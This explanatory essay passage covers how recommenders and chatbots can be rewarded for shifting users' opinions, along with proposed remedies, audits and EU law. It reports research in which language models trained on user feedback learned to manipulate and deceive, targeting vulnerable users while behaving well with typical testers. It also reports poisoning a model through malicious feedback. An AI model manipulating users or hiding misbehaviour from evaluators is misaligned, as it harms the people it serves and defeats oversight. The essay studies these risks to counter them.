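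Companies do reward long-run engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system that Pinterest uses in several parts of its platform. The system rewards recommendations that lead people to have longer sessions and to use the site beyond their established interests. It improved engagement and retention in randomised tests. The incentive in Ben's example is therefore more than a theoretical possibility, though this isn't evidence that Pinterest changes anyone's opinions.

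A recommender can also prolong the effect of a brief outside influence. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment on a temporary content-moderation campaign. The campaign changed users' behaviour, the recommender learned from it, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended.

### Rewarding only the next click

If the feed counted only Ben's next click, it would never show him a provocative post, because he is more likely to click a post he already agrees with. But enforcing such a short horizon is harder than it sounds.

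Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and earns it one point in the next round, so an agent that counts only the present round should never cooperate. Ordinary learning algorithms behaved as expected. But agents often cooperated when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that had cooperated tended to be ahead when they were compared, so the copying spread their behaviour. Agents trained with Q-learning, the method Kasirzadeh and Evans used, also cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three runs out of five, even with no weight on future rewards.

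A company might create the same problem by training each version of its feed on immediate clicks and then keeping the version that retained the most users.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited later from its own earlier actions. The rotation worked in their simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

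A short horizon can also create incentives to influence people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which wins the next click but erodes users' trust in the feed. A system with a longer horizon would avoid clickbait, and that was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

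### Chatbots that learn from approval

A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings can be rewarded for influencing a user within a single conversation. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else, so a test on typical users would probably miss the manipulation.

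Someone with an agenda can also supply the feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can teach a model incorrect information, which it then repeats to others.

Personalisation gives a chatbot more information it could use to shift a user's opinions. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalised models but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's objectives come to seem like the user's preferences after long use. If Ben came to prefer − this way, his thumbs-up would look like evidence that the chatbot was serving him well.

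### A penalty for leaving the natural course

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues let the recommender plan ahead but penalise it for shifting people's preferences away from how they would otherwise have developed. Their method has three steps.

1. **Learn how preferences change.** A neural network studies past records of what users saw and chose, and learns to predict each user's next preferences. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the designer has to assume how they lead to choices.
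2. **Simulate the alternatives.** The network predicts how the same users would change under a new recommender, and how they would change under one that picked items at random. Carroll and colleagues call the second path "natural preference shifts".
3. **Add the penalty.** The designer trains the new recommender on a reward that also takes account of the preferences users started with and those they would naturally have developed.

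If u is a list of a user's preferences and x describes the item they choose, the item's value to them is u·x, which is large when the two match. At each moment t, the recommender's reward is the expected value of

x_t·u_t + ν₁ x_t·u_0 + ν₂ x_t·u_t^random.

The first term is the item's value to the user as they are now. The other two are its value to the user as they were at the start and as they would have been under random recommendations. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how strong the penalty is. A feed that turned a keen gardener into a gambler would score well on the first term and badly on the other two.

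Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose choices were more predictable with some preferences than with others, which created an incentive for the recommender to shift their preferences. The table gives total scores per session, averaged over 1,000 sessions, for recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves.

| Value of chosen items, judged by | Next step only | Long-run | Next step only, penalised | Long-run, penalised |
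|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-run recommender got the most engagement, but its users chose items that they would have disliked if their preferences had developed naturally. The penalty reversed this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, which seems to understate it. Engagement was about 8% lower than with the unpenalised next-step recommender, but 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-run recommender, which is the baseline a company that already optimises for the long run would use.

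In practice, a company would have to train and evaluate the recommender on the learned model of its users. The learned model ranked the penalised and unpenalised long-run recommenders correctly, but it made the unpenalised one look better than it was. For a recommender trained on simulated users, the model estimated the sum of the three scores at 7.17, when it was actually 3.36. A company that relied on such estimates would underestimate the harm. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose a setting where manipulation benefits the recommender, and that real people's preferences are likely to change in more complicated ways.

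A penalty makes steering less profitable but doesn't forbid it. Suppose a sponsor pays Ana and Ben's chatbot e for each unit their combined position rises, and the penalty is k times the sum of their squared shifts. With the attention weights used before, the most profitable stance is u = 3e/(2k), up to the maximum of 1. To keep the stance below 0.1, k must be more than 15 times e. If the sponsor then doubled the payment, the stance would double too, up to the maximum.

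### No credit for changed opinions

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the reward for influence. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and deliberate action can easily harm it. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs.

In the causal influence diagrams mentioned earlier, a path-specific objective counts only the paths from action to reward that don't pass through the delicate part. The feed gets credit when Ben clicks on a post he likes, but not for changing what he will click on later. If U is the total reward, a is the action and Z is the user's opinion, the recommender maximises

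U(a, Z under a default action)

instead of U(a, Z under a). The opinion in the calculation follows the course it would have taken under the default action, whatever the recommender actually does.

In Ben's example, the calculation keeps his opinion at −1/3. Provoking him with five posts and then showing him ten he agrees with now gets 1 + 10 × 2/3, or 7.7 clicks, while leaving him alone gets 10. Over any longer run, provoking him loses the same 2.3 clicks, so the feed never gains by it.

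Farquhar and colleagues use an example to show how this differs from freezing the world. An agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path, because its calculation assumes the person stays where they are. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Similarly, if Ben became a keen − supporter after watching a debate, the feed could show him more − posts, but it would gain nothing by causing that change itself.

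Designers can estimate the default course of the opinion by simulating a trusted recommender, writing a rule for how opinions normally change, or assuming the opinion stays at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues tested all three methods in the news simulation from Krueger and colleagues, where seeing a topic always makes users more interested in it. All three slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with little effect on accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time.

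But the drift continued, and even random recommendations caused some. Removing the incentive protects users only if their opinions are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them rarely do harm. The researchers suggest that political preferences might be stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions. That may be true of committed voters, but it seems less likely for undecided ones, whose opinions are not yet firm.

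The two remedies treat accidental influence differently. Suppose one post earns slightly more clicks than another but also happens to make Ben more extreme. A recommender with the path-specific objective chooses that post because the objective doesn't count the effect on Ben, while a strong enough penalty would rule it out. But the penalty also discourages a post that changes Ben's mind with a good argument. Krueger and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer a recommender with no incentive to change people over one with an incentive to keep them the same.

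Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can't identify path-specific effects beyond a single step without further assumptions. A company would need a simulator of its users, and a regulator checking the calculation would have to trust that simulator.

### No neutral baseline

Both remedies depend on what users would have thought otherwise, and critics can object that no choice of this baseline is neutral. Random recommendations inherit any slant in the available posts, though they may seem the fairest choice. If 80% of posts favour +, a random feed has an average stance of 0.6. With the chatbot's attention weights, that feed would put Ben at −0.086, whereas with no feed he would be at −0.333. Measured against the random feed, a feed that left him at −0.333 would be penalised for moving him towards −.

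The natural course of a person's opinions may also be bad. People can drift into prejudice or despair without a recommender, and someone who uses a therapy chatbot wants to change that course. A rule that holds the system to the natural course would prevent it from helping them do so.

Even an agreed baseline leaves some incentives to influence people. Carroll and colleagues (2024) adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man named Derek who most wants to be a poet. He isn't pursuing this ambition, and he would hate being a poet if he became one. Without an assistant's influence, he would keep the ambition. An assistant judged by those natural preferences would therefore gain by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, however miserable he became.

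They compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count when preferences change, and find a fault in each.

| Whose judgement the system serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | It can do anything that leaves them satisfied |
| The person at the start | It can prevent them from changing their mind |
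| The person as they would naturally have become | It can still gain from influence, as with Derek |
| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often it can only do nothing |
| The person at the next step only | It can still gain from tricks such as clickbait |
| One version of the person that the designer picks | Someone has to decide which version is right |
| Every version the person could become | Often it can only do nothing |

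The last row is their own proposal for telling good influence from bad. An action passes only if no version of the person the system could bring about would prefer that the system had done nothing. Ana could end up on either side. Telling her where to vote would pass, but arguing for + would probably fail, because a future Ana who supported − would object. This rule best fits the idea of protecting undecided people, but it would also forbid much of the advice that someone like Mia Taylor asked for.

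The objection is strong against anyone who claims to have found the correct baseline, but weaker against using a baseline in a rule, because an imperfect baseline that a regulator publishes in advance still limits what a company can do. In the simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, the choice among three baselines made little difference. The choice would matter much more on a political question where most of the available posts favour one side.

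### Auditing a feed from outside

An auditor can test whether a feed treats people differently when it shouldn't, although looking at posts won't reveal an incentive. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, design an audit for any rule of the form "the algorithm should behave similarly for these two users". For example, a rule might require that medical advice about COVID-19 not depend on a user's politics. The auditor gives the algorithm two invented profiles that differ only in the characteristic that shouldn't matter and compares the results. The auditor has black-box access, meaning they can choose inputs and see outputs but can't see how the algorithm works. The audit needs no real users or personal data.

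Their measure of similarity is whether the two feeds could lead someone to different decisions. The auditor estimates the parameters θ and θ′ that describe each feed, and fails the platform if

(θ − θ′)ᵀ I(θ) (θ − θ′) ≥ (2/m) χ²_r(1 − ε).

m is the number of posts in each feed, r is the number of parameters, and ε is the chance of a false accusation that the auditor will accept. I(θ), the Fisher information, measures how precisely θ can be estimated from the posts. The right-hand side is a standard statistical threshold that falls as the feeds get longer.

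Suppose every post favours + or −, and the auditor's two profiles differ only in party. One gets a feed with 60% + posts and the other a feed with 40%. The only parameter is the share of + posts, and the left-hand side is 0.2²/(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.167. At ε = 5%, the threshold is 0.192 for feeds of 40 posts and 0.154 for feeds of 50, so the platform passes with the shorter feeds and fails with the longer ones.

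Cen and Shah prove that, under certain assumptions, the audit's guarantee extends to users whose reactions the auditor knows nothing about. In effect, the audit protects "the most gullible user", whose beliefs follow the content more closely than anyone else's. Cen and Shah also find that platforms can often pass the audit without losing revenue by showing more varied posts, because these reveal less about the parameters.

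That leniency may be a loophole. With 100 posts, a pair of feeds with 55% and 45% + posts passes, but a pair with 95% and 85% fails. In the averaging models, only a feed's average stance matters, and the two feeds in each pair differ by 0.2, so the more varied pair would push Ana and Ben apart just as far as the pair that fails.

A counterfactual audit also misses a slant that everyone receives. A chatbot that promoted + to every user would pass because it would treat any two profiles alike, although the vote-swap test would catch it if the opinions it received were evenly balanced. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) adapts the audit to compare each user's feed with a baseline feed for the same user, such as a chronological feed of the accounts they follow. The audit would then detect a + slant if those accounts were more balanced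 than the user's feed.

Cen and colleagues argue that this baseline fits US free-speech law because it depends on the user's choices, not on a regulator's idea of acceptable content. They concede that someone who follows conspiracy theorists would still get conspiracy theories. A feed can also shift the baseline toward its own slant by changing whom people follow, as it did when Ben found the + activist. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) also develops audits against a reference feed and between pairs of users, again with only black-box access.

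### Measuring control over recommendations

In *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) explain how to build other causal audits. The auditor chooses something to change, an outcome to watch and a way to turn the outcome into a number. They use this method to measure users' control over what they see. Reachability is the highest probability a user can give a particular recommendation by changing their own ratings. Instability is how much another user can change that user's recommendations. An auditor can calculate both over several future rounds, or look back at how different past ratings would have changed today's recommendations.

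They tested these measures on about a million film ratings from 6,040 people. Allowing five rounds of changes instead of one increased both users' control over their own recommendations and other people's control over those recommendations. A standard system that matched users with items gave people more control than a neural network that tracked the order of users' ratings, but was easier for others to manipulate. In the backward-looking tests on the standard system, making recommendations less random increased users' control and reduced other people's, although the paper's introduction and conclusion describe this pattern inconsistently.

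The auditor must be able to change ratings and see how the system responds. If the company also reveals how each rating affects the recommendation probabilities, the auditor can calculate reachability more accurately. For instability, black-box access gave the same results. Neither measure includes what users think, so a person could have complete control over their feed and still change their mind because of it.

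Each check therefore needs different access and leaves a different gap:

| Check | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two invented users | Chosen inputs and their outputs | A slant that everyone receives |
| Comparing a feed with the user's baseline | Both feeds | Influence on whom the user follows |
| Reachability and instability | Ability to change ratings | Changes in opinion |
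| Retraining without influence on users | Training method and a user simulator | Anything the simulator gets wrong |

The last row is the test in Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of tampering. It is the only one of the four that checks the incentive itself, and it is the hardest for an outsider to run. An inspector could more easily read the reward function and confirm that it includes a penalty, but would still need to know whether the penalty's baseline is good.

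The most direct way to check a chatbot is to test it on people. Akbulut and colleagues ran such tests on public policy, finance and health, with participants in the US, the UK and India. Some of their earlier results appeared in Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro. These tests can reveal manipulation without access to the training objective, but in this case the developer was testing its own model.

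### What European law requires

European Union law contains partial versions of several of these constraints. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommenders and why some count more than others. It does not limit what a recommender may optimize, so a platform can comply by stating that it ranks posts by predicted engagement and still have an incentive to change Ben's opinions.

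Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. This version resembles the baseline feed of Cen and colleagues, but the law doesn't require the profiled feed to stay close to it. A feed without profiling should pass an audit that compares users by their personal traits, since it doesn't use those traits, but it could still give everyone the same slant.

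The Act gives regulators more access than a black-box audit needs. Very large platforms must assess the risks their systems pose to elections and civic debate, pay for independent audits, and explain how their recommenders are designed and tested if the Commission asks. Regulators could use these powers to check whether a recommender is rewarded for long-run engagement, but the Act does not require a path-specific objective or a penalty for shifting opinions.

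Article 5 of the AI Act is closer to a rule against steering. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

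Like the definition of a shift, the ban compares what the person decided with what they would otherwise have decided. But its other conditions exclude most of the cases discussed here. A chatbot that openly argued for + with accurate facts could move Ana a long way without breaking the ban. A feed that covertly moved many voters slightly might also escape it, because significant harm would be difficult to show. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It would protect some of the people whom the models of Williams and Carroll learned to target, but not someone who was merely easy to persuade.

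Enforcement has mostly concerned transparency and design. In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, for misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users who choose a feed without profiling keep it, instead of switching them back to the profiled one. The AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing the authorities that enforce the bans.

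Two cases against TikTok deal more directly with what a recommender does to people. In December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential vote, the Commission began investigating whether TikTok had managed the risks its recommender posed to elections. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its highly personalised recommender, broke the Digital Services Act. That finding concerns compulsive use, so the Commission did not have to show that the recommender had changed anyone's opinion.
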